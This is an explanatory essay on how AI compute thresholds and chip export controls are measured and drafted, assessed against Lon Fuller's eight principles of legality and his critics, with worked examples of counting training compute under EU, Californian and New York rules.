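# Designing AI compute rules that developers can foresee and comply with

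## Compute rules and eight tests for judging them

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence partly through the computing power it uses, called compute. Some laws attach duties to any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute. Others require companies to get a licence before they export powerful chips or supply them to data centres that serve certain foreign customers. These companies commit large sums to chips, buildings and training runs long before they see a return, so they need to know early what the law will require.

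Legal philosophers have long asked whether a law allows people that knowledge. The rule of law is the ideal that officials use power under public, general rules laid down in advance, and are legally accountable for how they use it. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight tests for such rules. These tests apply to limits on computing power as readily as to parking regulations.

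### Training compute and chip performance

A developer trains a model by feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

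Chip performance is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the compute a training run uses to the distance a car travels, which makes a chip's performance the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is $10^{25}$ FLOP. To reach it, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or some 4,000 for three months, and more in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

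Export controls need a measure of the chip itself, since nobody knows at shipment how many operations it will perform over its life. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers these controls, uses total processing performance (TPP). Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains that TPP is the chip's processing speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits each number takes up. The A100 reaches its 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$, just over the original US control threshold of 4,800. Regulators later added a lower threshold of 1,600 for some chips. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, thinks they were probably worried that Chinese companies could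 train large models on greater quantities of weaker chips.

TPP can also be summed across chips, and the regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, require licence applicants to do so. A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s or a smaller number of newer chips. A data centre exactly at that threshold, working at full speed on 16-bit numbers, would take about five months to complete a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

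### Why regulators count compute

Regulators want to know whether a model could do serious harm. They cannot observe that directly, especially before the model exists, so they look for an observable proxy. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best candidate for a first filter.

Compute is a single number that a developer can easily work out from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from records of hardware use, although what to include in the count is not fully settled. It is equally important that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it before release, whereas evaluators can test a model's abilities only after it has been trained. A legal duty based on compute can therefore begin early enough to be useful, for instance by requiring a developer to protect a model against theft during training.

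Large amounts of compute are also concentrated in a few organizations. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run costs about 7 million dollars at $10^{25}$ FLOP and about 70 million at $10^{26}$. These estimates assume optimistic rental prices and exclude staff and everything except the final large run. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small firms, although a fixed threshold will exempt fewer of them each year because the computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Concentration should also make compute use easier to check, since a cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can see how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing thresholds still rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and no jurisdiction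 it examined has an independent technical means of verifying them.

The weak point is the connection between compute and danger, which has three links. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, in a regular pattern that researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, but unevenly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability then appeared quite suddenly at around $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The last link, from capability to risk, depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

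Technical progress further weakens the link between training compute and capability. By one estimate, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget would. Work on a model after its main training run can improve it as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that capability also comes increasingly from computation at the time of use, such as when a model reasons longer before answering, while the thresholds count only training compute.

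*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature on compute thresholds: some authors support them if they are well designed, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only in combination with closer measures of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats the proxy problem as common to all thresholds, since they must centre on what can be measured. Heim and Koessler would let a crude measure trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and evaluating the model, and would use the evaluation results to decide on the more burdensome ones. This answers much of the criticism where the duty is to report, but less of it where the compute figure alone determines whether a company needs permission to act.

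### Three kinds of compute rule

Compute rules differ in what triggers them and what they require. The AI Act is the main example of duties triggered by a model's training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but does not have to ask permission. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed reporting duties above $10^{26}$ operations until President Trump revoked it.

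Licences for chips, or for remote access to them, restrict the supply of compute. The US rule of November 2026 deals with companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but can use them remotely in a data centre elsewhere. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

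A government could also require developers to get its approval before training or releasing a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which a compute threshold flags planned training runs for an audit or risk assessment before they start, without needlessly slowing low-risk runs. The threshold determines only who must apply, and an official then decides whether the run goes ahead by judging its risk. The same proposal would make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part, which would link model approval to hardware licensing.

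These rules apply to different businesses, and each has to make decisions well in advance. A developer sets a model's size, data and budget before a training run that may use tens of thousands of chips. By then it needs to know whether the run will cross a threshold, because security measures for the training period have to be ready on the first day. If it also needs approval, it must plan around a decision it does not control.

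Cloud and data-centre operators choose sites, power supplies and customers years before a building is full. How they connect their buildings also matters under the November rule, which counts "linked data centers" towards a single total. These are facilities that share work over a network as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate computing for the affected customers from the rest.

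A chip exporter has to judge at the time of sale what a buyer will do with the goods and who ultimately owns the buyer's customers. The rule also covers later transfers and changes of use. Chip designers perhaps have the longest wait, because they fix a product's performance long before they sell it, and a performance threshold of 4,800 or 1,600 can determine which markets it may enter.

### The eight tests

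Fuller introduced his tests through the story of a king who tries to make law and fails in several different ways. The wording below closely follows a summary by the legal scholar David Luban, which *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) adopts. The examples of failure are everyday ones.

| Test | What it requires | An everyday failure |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Law takes the form of general rules. | A council orders one named café to close at nine and lets all the others stay open. |
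| Publication | The government publishes its laws and keeps none secret. | A town fines drivers in a no-parking zone that appears on no sign or map. |
| Prospectivity | A law applies to conduct after its making. | A city bans wood stoves in June and fines households that lit them in January. |
| Clarity | People can understand the law, and it is not too vague. | A park notice forbids "unsuitable behaviour" and gives no further detail. |
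| Consistency | Laws do not contradict one another. | The fire code says a shop's back door must stay unlocked; the security code says it must stay locked. |
| Possibility of compliance | People are able to do what the law demands. | A tax office wants a form back by Friday and issues the form on Monday. |
| Stability | The law does not change too rapidly. | A town changes its rules for sorting rubbish every week. |
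| Congruence | Officials apply the law as it stands on the page. | A sign allows two hours' parking, and wardens ticket cars after one. |

Two of these tests, clarity and generality, need some care when applied to compute rules. A law can be clear even if most people need help to follow it. Much modern law is technical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) notes that professionals need to be able to get a reliable picture of such law. A threshold in FLOP can therefore be clear even if most people have never heard of a FLOP. Generality cannot rule out every decision about a single company, since granting a licence is such a decision. The encyclopedia quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for the usual reading, that particular decisions are acceptable if "open and relatively stable general rules" guide them.

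### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish two ways of writing a legal requirement, rules and standards. A rule fixes its content in advance. If the speed limit is 55 miles per hour, a driver can tell from the speedometer whether they are complying. A standard leaves some of its content for someone to judge in each case, as when the law requires a "reasonable speed" and a court later considers the traffic, the weather and the state of the road.

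Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between the two as a question of when to make the law precise. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to apply, because people must work out what the law means for an act they are planning, and a court must do the same again afterwards. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it means for them.

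Rules, however, fit some cases badly. A speed limit of 55 forbids driving at 60 on an empty road in good weather and permits 50 in fog. A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP will likewise cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, because compute is a crude proxy for danger. A capability trigger, a legal test that depends on what a model can do, addresses the danger directly but is usually a standard rather than a rule. Somebody has to decide how much help a model would have to give an inexperienced attacker before it counted as dangerous, and that decision may come after the developer has spent the money.

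Most real provisions mix the two. Anyone with a list of chips can check the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November rule. But it takes judgement to decide whether two sites operate as a unified whole, or what an exporter knew on the day of the sale, so a company can get the arithmetic right and still be unsure how the rule applies to it.

Fuller's tests concern the form of a rule and how officials administer it, not whether the policy is wise. Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, observes that nearly all of them are about form, with congruence coming close to procedure. He would add a second list that includes an impartial hearing, reasons for the decision and a right of appeal. Some jurists also include human rights in the rule of law, while others, including Raz, warn against confusing the rule of law with the rule of good law. On the narrower view, a statute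 that banned every training run above $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP could pass all eight tests if the legislature published it well in advance and officials enforced it as written, even though it would stop a student from training a model on one rented A100 for little more than a week. A government might also be right to issue a secret order that averted a catastrophe, even though the order would fail the publication test.

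## Why law should be foreseeable: Fuller's argument and its critics

A sceptic may ask why failing one of Fuller's tests should count against a secret order that averts a catastrophe. Fuller's answer depends on his view of law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". He thought that anyone who takes up this enterprise also takes on obligations to the people who have to live under the rules, an idea that Rex, the king in his story, never grasps.

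### King Rex

Rex comes to the throne as a reformer and repeals all existing law. He finds that he cannot generalize well enough to write a new code, so he decides disputes one at a time, but after hundreds of decisions nobody can find a pattern in them. He then takes lessons in generalization and writes one, but keeps it secret because he is unsure of its quality. When his subjects protest, he offers to settle each year's disputes at the start of the next, with full reasons. They answer that they need to know the rules before they act.

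Rex then publishes the code, but not even lawyers can understand it. Experts redraft it in clear language, which reveals that its provisions contradict one another. Irritated, Rex orders a revision that removes the contradictions but makes the demands stricter. A subject summoned to the throne now has ten seconds to appear instead of ten days. A milder version follows, but Rex amends it daily. When the text finally settles, he returns to judging cases, but his judgments bear no relation to it, and he dies without having made any law, good or bad.

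Boyle (1992), in *Legal Realism and the Social Contract*, quotes Fuller's moral that there are "eight distinct routes to disaster", one for each test. Rex means well for most of his reign, and several of his failures begin as attempts to fix the previous one. This makes him a better warning to regulators than a cruel king would be.

### From guidance to a duty to obey

Fuller's argument begins with the idea that law works through the choices of the people it governs. A government could stop very large training runs by cutting the power to a data centre, whatever the developer thought about it, but a compute threshold works only if the developer learns of it and decides to stay below it. Law therefore treats each person it governs as "a responsible agent, capable of understanding and following rules", in Fuller's words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

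A rule can guide a choice only if the person choosing can find it, understand it and do what it requires. Each of Fuller's eight tests rules out one way a rule can fail to guide people. A developer deciding the size of a training run cannot be guided by a threshold that the legislature will set next year, or by two thresholds that conflict. If officials ignore the published threshold, the developer cannot use it to predict what they will do.

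This shows only that a ruler who wants to guide people by rules had better pass the tests. To argue that citizens have a duty to obey, Fuller adds an idea he credits to the sociologist Georg Simmel, that government and citizens have reciprocal obligations. The government announces its rules and assures citizens that it will judge their conduct by those rules and no others, and citizens observe the rules in return. If the government breaks this bond "finally and completely", Fuller writes, the citizen's duty no longer has any basis. His claim is about whether people ought to obey, not the empirical question of whether fair treatment makes them more likely to do so.

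The first chapter of *The Morality of Law* supports this with a general account of duty. Fuller thinks our duties have a "fail-safe" point based on reciprocity. Once it is perfectly clear that you have no intention of treating me as you would wish to be treated, I am released from my duty to you. He does not think this makes every duty a bargain, and someone who refused to treat others decently until they promised the same in return would have misunderstood the Golden Rule. A citizen's duty to vote, for example, loses its force if there is no likelihood that anyone will count the ballot. Fuller returns to this example when he discusses congruence. A person can still follow a rule that officials disregard, he says, but at some point doing so becomes as futile as casting a vote that will never be counted.

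Reciprocity is the most vulnerable step in the argument. Fuller says people accept a duty most readily when they have taken it on voluntarily, get something of equal value in return, and might be owed the same duty tomorrow. He thinks traders in a market come closest to meeting these conditions, and he admits that the roles of citizen and government are much less reversible. A chip exporter did not agree to export controls and can never impose them on BIS. Boyle also points out a tension with Fuller's work as a leading scholar of contract law. There, Fuller denied that anyone could work out fixed formal conditions of validity from the idea of an agreement alone, without looking at the society around it. Yet he appears to derive eight such conditions from an implied agreement between government and citizen.

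Despite Boyle's criticism, the bargain still explains why it is unfair to penalize people who relied on the rule as announced. It is less convincing as a complete account of why people should obey, because they often have other reasons to do so. If a regulator enforces a security rule erratically, a developer may have less of a duty to the regulator, but it still has a strong reason to protect a dangerous model from theft.

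### Total and partial failure

Fuller held that total failure on any one of the eight tests produces something "not properly called a legal system at all", except in the loose sense in which a void contract is a kind of contract. This follows from the point about guidance, since passing the other seven tests does not make up for failing one completely. If a government kept all its laws secret, people could not be guided by them, even if the laws were clear, consistent and stable.

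Partial failure is different, because every real legal system falls short somewhere. Fuller separates a morality of duty, which sets the minimum for living together, from a morality of aspiration, which concerns excellence. He borrows Adam Smith's comparison of the minimum to the rules of grammar and excellence to what critics say about fine writing. Fuller treats most of his tests as largely matters of aspiration, since nobody can state exactly how clear or stable a law must be. Publication comes nearest to a strict duty, because a government can easily tell whether it has published a law.

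Lawmakers sometimes have good reason not to meet every one of Fuller's tests in full. Fuller imagines a statute that makes marriages valid only if the certificate carries a special stamp. The printing press breaks down, the stamps do not arrive, and couples marry without them. The legislature later passes a retrospective law validating those marriages, because nobody could have followed the original rule.

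Fuller also applied his argument to single rules, which matters more for compute policy than the collapse of whole legal systems. He saw no rational ground for a moral obligation to obey a rule that the government kept secret or that was impossible to follow. On that view, a company could have no moral obligation to follow a licence condition that BIS had never disclosed to it, although American export law as a whole would still be law. Vagueness usually weakens the obligation less. A company that understands most of what a threshold requires is still obliged to follow that part, but can legitimately complain about the rest.

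### Planning and the sharpness of a knife

The economist Friedrich Hayek made similar demands of law, starting from questions of freedom and economic planning. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he argued that governments should not keep using wartime methods, with officials directing a country's labour and materials, in peacetime. He wanted fixed rules that would allow people "to foresee with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers". Under such rules, officials do not need the detailed knowledge of everyone's circumstances that they lack, because people and businesses can act on what they know themselves. In 1960 Hayek added that a person can use a general rule much as they would use a law of nature. A developer can use a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in this way, planning around it as they would around the capacity of the local power grid, without having to guess what an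 official will decide.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when officials routinely act on their own discretion, they disappoint particular expectations and also leave people unable to form expectations at all. People then plan and invest over shorter periods, which is a serious problem in an industry that commits money to data centres years ahead.

But Hayek asked for more than predictability. He wanted rules that were not aimed at any particular person or situation, made by a government with no specific results in view. Export controls such as the November 2026 rule target particular countries by design, so Hayek's full position would rule out the policy itself, however well BIS drafted it. A government can accept his argument that businesses need to predict official action without accepting his hostility to intervention, and anyone who thinks chip controls are justified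 will have to separate the two.

Joseph Raz made a more modest claim for the rule of law. He called it a virtue of law in the way that sharpness is a virtue of a knife. A surgeon and a murderer both want a sharp knife, and good and bad governments can both use law that people are able to follow. He also called it a "negative" virtue, because it mainly prevents evils that only law could have created. For example, a data-centre operator needs protection against arbitrary licence refusals only because the government has the power to refuse licences.

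Raz thought predictable law mattered, and he connected it with respect for people as beings who can plan their own futures. But he considered it one virtue among several, which may sometimes have to yield to the others. On that view, a clumsy compute threshold might be worth having if the danger were great enough.

### Hart's objection

Fuller's most influential opponent was the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. As a legal positivist, Hart thought that whether a rule is law depends on social facts, such as how people made it, and not on its moral merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that holding this view does not imply approving of a law's content or deciding to obey it.

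Hart reviewed *The Morality of Law* in 1965. He accepted that lawmakers should generally follow the eight principles but denied that the principles were a morality. He saw them as principles of efficiency, which help people do a job well whatever the job is. Hart wrote that poisoners have such principles too, such as avoiding any poison that makes the victim vomit, and that speaking of the morality of poisoning would only cause confusion. Positivists also point to apartheid in South Africa and slavery in the United States as evidence that a government can draft laws carefully, apply them evenly and still do terrible wrong with them.

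Fuller (1958) had already responded to this kind of criticism in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* by arguing that "coherence and goodness have more affinity than coherence and evil". He thought that even vicious regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. Apartheid is strong evidence against any firm version of this claim about how governments behave.

Fuller gave a better reply in the revised edition of 1969, where he distinguished law from managerial direction. Managers give instructions to achieve their own goals and can depart from those instructions when the goals require it, whereas lawmakers have to keep to their rules because other people rely on them as a framework for pursuing their own goals. In another essay he compared law with language, which "sets us free by imposing limits". Chip makers, cloud providers and developers likewise depend on export rules when they make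 contracts with one another, as well as when they deal with the government.

Moreover, a government that cared only about control would sometimes do better to break the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws address both citizens and the officials who deal with disobedience. A secret law cannot guide citizens, but the police can still use it to decide whom to arrest. The legal philosopher John Finnis concluded that a tyrant has no sufficient reason of his own to accept the discipline of law. A government that keeps to the tests even when secrecy would serve it better shows its subjects some respect, and efficiency does not explain why it should.

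Hart could answer that the tests describe efficiency at one task, governing by rules, and that giving the police secret instructions is another. But then a government has to choose between the two, and that choice is a moral one. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since positivists also value the rule of law when governments observe it, but it could still affect a compute regulator. Suppose the regulator found that developers were stopping just short of its published threshold, and that a secret one would catch more of them. If the tests are only advice about effectiveness, the regulator can stop publishing the threshold without regret as soon as secrecy works better. If Fuller is right, secrecy wrongs the developers to some degree even when it is justified, and the regulator owes them a reason and some substitute protection.

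### Can administration do without discretion?

Complaints that rules are too rigid go back to Plato, who thought them poorly suited to human affairs because those affairs keep changing. The modern complaint concerns government agencies. The English jurist A. V. Dicey held in 1885 that the state may harm people or their property only after an ordinary court has found that they clearly broke the law. Read broadly, this principle would forbid officials to grant or refuse licences at their discretion, which would rule out most export control.

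Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, called such versions of the rule of law "extravagant" and "absurd" in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He argued that modern government cannot do without discretion, and that discretion lets officials reach just results in individual cases. He thought legislation should authorize and structure it. Among other measures, he wanted agencies to publish their policies, give reasons and openly follow their own precedents.

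The legal philosopher Kristen Rundle, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry in June 2026, takes the challenge further. Lists like Fuller's fit statutes addressed directly to citizens. Many modern statutes instead set up a framework and leave an agency to write the detailed rules and policies, so a critic who examines only the statute will miss much of the law that companies face. Rundle also suggests asking why critics oppose discretion. Some object to its form, because it leaves officials a choice, while others dislike the regulatory state and find discretion a convenient target. Waldron defends standards as a way of engaging people's own judgement.

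This objection seriously weakens the positions of Dicey and the Hayek of 1944. It weakens Fuller's less, because he treated most of his tests as matters of degree and recognized that enacted rules do not suit every task of government. The objection also does not justify withholding from applicants how BIS will judge their cases. BIS cannot list in advance every method a buyer might use to divert chips, so somebody has to judge each case, but it can publish the factors it considers, such as who owns the buyer and how the site is secured. An exporter can then prepare a strong application or decide not to make one. If the only criterion is "the national interest", the exporter can do little except apply and wait. Davis's argument supports case-by-case judgement under either approach, but he wanted that judgement to be structured, and only the published factors provide that structure.

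### Fuller's concession about economic allocation

Fuller's own work poses a more awkward difficulty for applying the eight tests to chip licences. Late in *The Morality of Law*, he considers agencies that distribute economic resources and concludes, in a passage Waldron quotes, that "adjudication is an ineffective instrument for economic management". Fuller used "adjudication" to mean the method of courts, in which the parties present evidence and arguments and a decision-maker applies established principles to them. He warned that lawyers are inclined to "judicialize" every function of government because this is the procedure they know.

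Fuller thought that judges and economic managers need opposite things. A manager has to look for whatever facts turn out to be relevant and change course when conditions change, whereas a judge works from facts that the law has already marked as relevant and declares rights that have to hold firm for a while to mean anything. Fuller developed the point in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), where he compared some allocation problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others.

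How far this affects chip licensing depends on what the licence is for. If an official only has to decide whether a buyer is likely to pass chips to a prohibited user, the answer rarely depends on who else has applied, so the official can apply published criteria to one case at a time, much as a court would. But suppose a government capped the total computing power that could go to a region, and ten applicants wanted chips when the cap allowed enough for only three. Each licence would leave less for the others, so meeting the conditions could not by itself give an applicant a right to a licence. The best distribution might depend on electricity supplies, competing research projects and next year's chips.

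Rationing would also bring the government's plans into conflict with companies' plans, because officials would want to reassign chips as circumstances changed, while an operator that had built a data centre around its allocation would need that allocation to last. Still, Fuller's concession is about adjudication and does not excuse a government from the other demands of legality. The government could announce the size of the quota, the method of distribution and the date of the next review. It could also use an auction or a published formula, so that officials would not have to pretend to have found the one correct answer to each application. Even without knowing whether they would receive chips, applicants would then know how the chips would be allocated and for how long.

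### Do companies have a claim to dignity?

Fuller believed that judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination". Waldron finds a similar respect for people in legal procedure. He argues that applying a rule to a person is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view and can explain it. Both arguments are about human beings, but compute rules mostly apply to corporations, some of them among the richest in the world.

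The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a comparable doubt about states under international law. States can know their obligations much more easily than individuals can, partly because they help make the treaties that bind them, and their liberty does not seem to matter in the way a person's does. Protecting that liberty can even harm individuals, as when a government invokes it against human rights law. Much of this applies to a large AI developer, which employs specialist lawyers and can lobby over a rule's wording, and whose freedom of action may put other people at risk. The comparison is imperfect, since companies do not sign the laws that bind them, and a government can ruin a company by refusing it a licence. Even so, a corporation has no life of its own to direct, and it is hard to see how a vague threshold could insult it.

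The dignity argument does apply to the people involved. An export manager who could face prosecution has the same claim to fair notice as anyone else, and so does a researcher working alone on rented chips. Citizens outside the industry also have an interest in foreseeable rules, because officials who can grant or refuse licences without public criteria can reward their political friends, and the public may never find out.

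Hayek's argument from planning applies to companies almost as well as it does to people, because companies also invest and rely on the law, whether or not they have dignity. But it gives companies a weaker claim than Fuller's argument from dignity gives people. Fuller's argument implies that an unforeseeable rule wrongs the person subject to it, even if the rule does some good. A government may weigh the losses from disrupted plans against the harm it hopes to prevent, and a large company can often bear more of those losses than a small one.

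## Numerical thresholds: clarity and consistency in counting compute

A company can plan around a compute threshold only if it can tell whether its model will exceed the threshold. For most models this is easy. A university that trains a language model with a thousandth of $10^{25}$ FLOP could miscalculate badly and still be sure that the threshold did not apply. For a developer close to the threshold, the answer may depend on how accurately it measures its compute and which work the law requires it to include. Fuller's test of clarity applies to both the measurement and the rules on what to include. His test of consistency also applies because the developer may have to count the same model's compute under European, Californian and New York law.

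### Two estimates of one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model's design. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer runs a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. Training compute $C$ is therefore roughly

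$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ their running time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of each chip, and $U$ the utilisation, or the share of that peak speed the chips achieve on average.

Suppose a developer trained a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 13.5 trillion tokens. The design method gives $6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.35 \times 10^{13}) = 9.72 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the European threshold of $10^{25}$. The developer used 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, for 30 days, and its engineers estimated utilisation at 40 per cent. The hardware method gives $10^4 \times (2.592 \times 10^6) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14})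 \times 0.40 \approx 1.03 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, just over the threshold.

The whole difference could come from the utilisation figure. At 38 per cent the two methods would agree, and at about 39 per cent the hardware estimate reaches the threshold. Few developers know their utilisation that precisely in advance, and they can measure it in more than one way. Many save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass. The chips do this extra work, so a hardware reading may include it, but the Commission excludes it from the count. If a developer repeated the entire forward pass, the hardware would perform eight operations per parameter and token, a third more than the six that count towards the threshold.

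The design formula has weaknesses too. It ignores the extra work of relating tokens to one another across a long passage, and it needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Number formats are simpler to handle because the Commission's count, unlike the TPP measure for chips, treats every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Providers may use either method, or another of their own, if they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent. With an estimate of $9.72 \times 10^{24}$, the true figure could then lie anywhere from $6.8 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.26 \times 10^{25}$. An estimate shows which side of the threshold a model falls on only if it is below about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ or above about $1.43 \times 10^{25}$. Between those figures, two careful developers could train identical models and reach opposite conclusions. The tolerance applies only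 to the estimate, while the AI Act's presumption depends on the computation actually used, so the duties may still apply to a provider whose honest estimate is below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that developers had no standard way of measuring training compute, and that this might be a problem for a regulator. They thought the exact method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30 per cent error amounts to little more than two months' growth. This reasoning works for a government deciding roughly which generation of models to supervise, but it does not help a developer that must decide now whether to notify. The law could protect that developer by letting it rely on a documented estimate, made by a published method, until its own records showed the estimate to be wrong.

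### What belongs in the count

The definition of training compute can change the total much more than measurement errors can. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble includes compute from activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the main run, which gives the model its general abilities, and fine-tuning is later training that adapts it. The Commission's guidelines provide much of the detail.

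California and New York set their thresholds at $10^{26}$ operations. Under California's SB 53, the count "shall include" the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act now uses the same sentence (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Neither law lists what to leave out.

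Such details can greatly change the compute counted for the 120-billion-parameter model. Suppose the design estimate covers only its pre-training. Before that run, the developer had an older model of the same size generate a trillion tokens of text and kept the best tenth for training. Generating text needs only forward passes, so this took about $2 \times (1.2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12} = 2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. After pre-training, the developer used another $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An earlier, abandoned attempt at the main run had also used compute, as had training the older model.

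| Work | Amount ($10^{24}$ FLOP) | Commission's guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.72 | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.20 | Included | Included |
| Writing synthetic text | 0.24 | Included if the text is not public | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned first attempt | 1.50 | Probably excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training the older model | 7.20 | Excluded | Not mentioned |

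For the same model and the same developer records, the European rule gives a total of $1.016 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the European threshold. The items that the two states name add up to $9.92 \times 10^{24}$, and a rule that counted everything would give $1.89 \times 10^{25}$.

The Commission's guidelines exclude compute that contributes to a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research. A failed run whose parameters the developer deletes seems to fit this description, although the guidelines do not list it. If the developer instead restarts from a saved copy, the work that produced the copy is part of the final model and should count. It is less clear whether to count the work done between the last saved copy and the crash, because the parameters it updated no longer exist. A short rule would settle this: count only the operations that led to the released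 model's parameters and the compute used to prepare its data.

The guidelines are unusually exact about synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. In the example this decides the outcome, because counting only the text the developer kept would give $9.94 \times 10^{24}$. But the Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic text, on the ground that nobody may be able to distinguish it from other public text. This makes sense for a company that downloads a dataset of unknown origin, but less sense for one that generated and published the text itself, since it knows how much compute it used. The exclusion would fit its stated reason better if it covered only public data that the provider did not generate.

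In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Producing the attempts can take more computation than updating the parameters. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This appears to include the attempts, but a provider need not count the compute used to train a separate model that scores them. California and New York name reinforcement learning but don't specify which of its operations count.

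Heim and Koessler would exclude compute used after pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws were derived from pre-training compute, so a threshold on cumulative compute has no empirical basis. They also considered later training too small to matter, usually around 1 per cent of pre-training compute and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. That argument has weakened since 2024, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. Their practical objection, that developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to keep revising the total, is still sound.

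In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission counts the compute used to train the student but not the teacher. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) notes that a student can rival its teacher with much less training compute, and suggests that California may need to include the teacher's compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose instead that regulators account for a reduction in training compute of up to about tenfold from distillation. A student trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP might then count as if it had used $10^{25}$.

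Both proposals have drawbacks. Adding the teacher's compute would bring even a tiny student model designed to run on a phone under the rules. The multiplier rests on experiments that, as Pistillo and Villalobos admit, were not designed to measure such savings, and a developer cannot tell from "up to" ten times which figure to use. The first version of New York's RAISE Act separately covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This was probably the clearest of the three approaches, because a developer usually knows what it distilled and what it spent, but the amended Act does not contain it.

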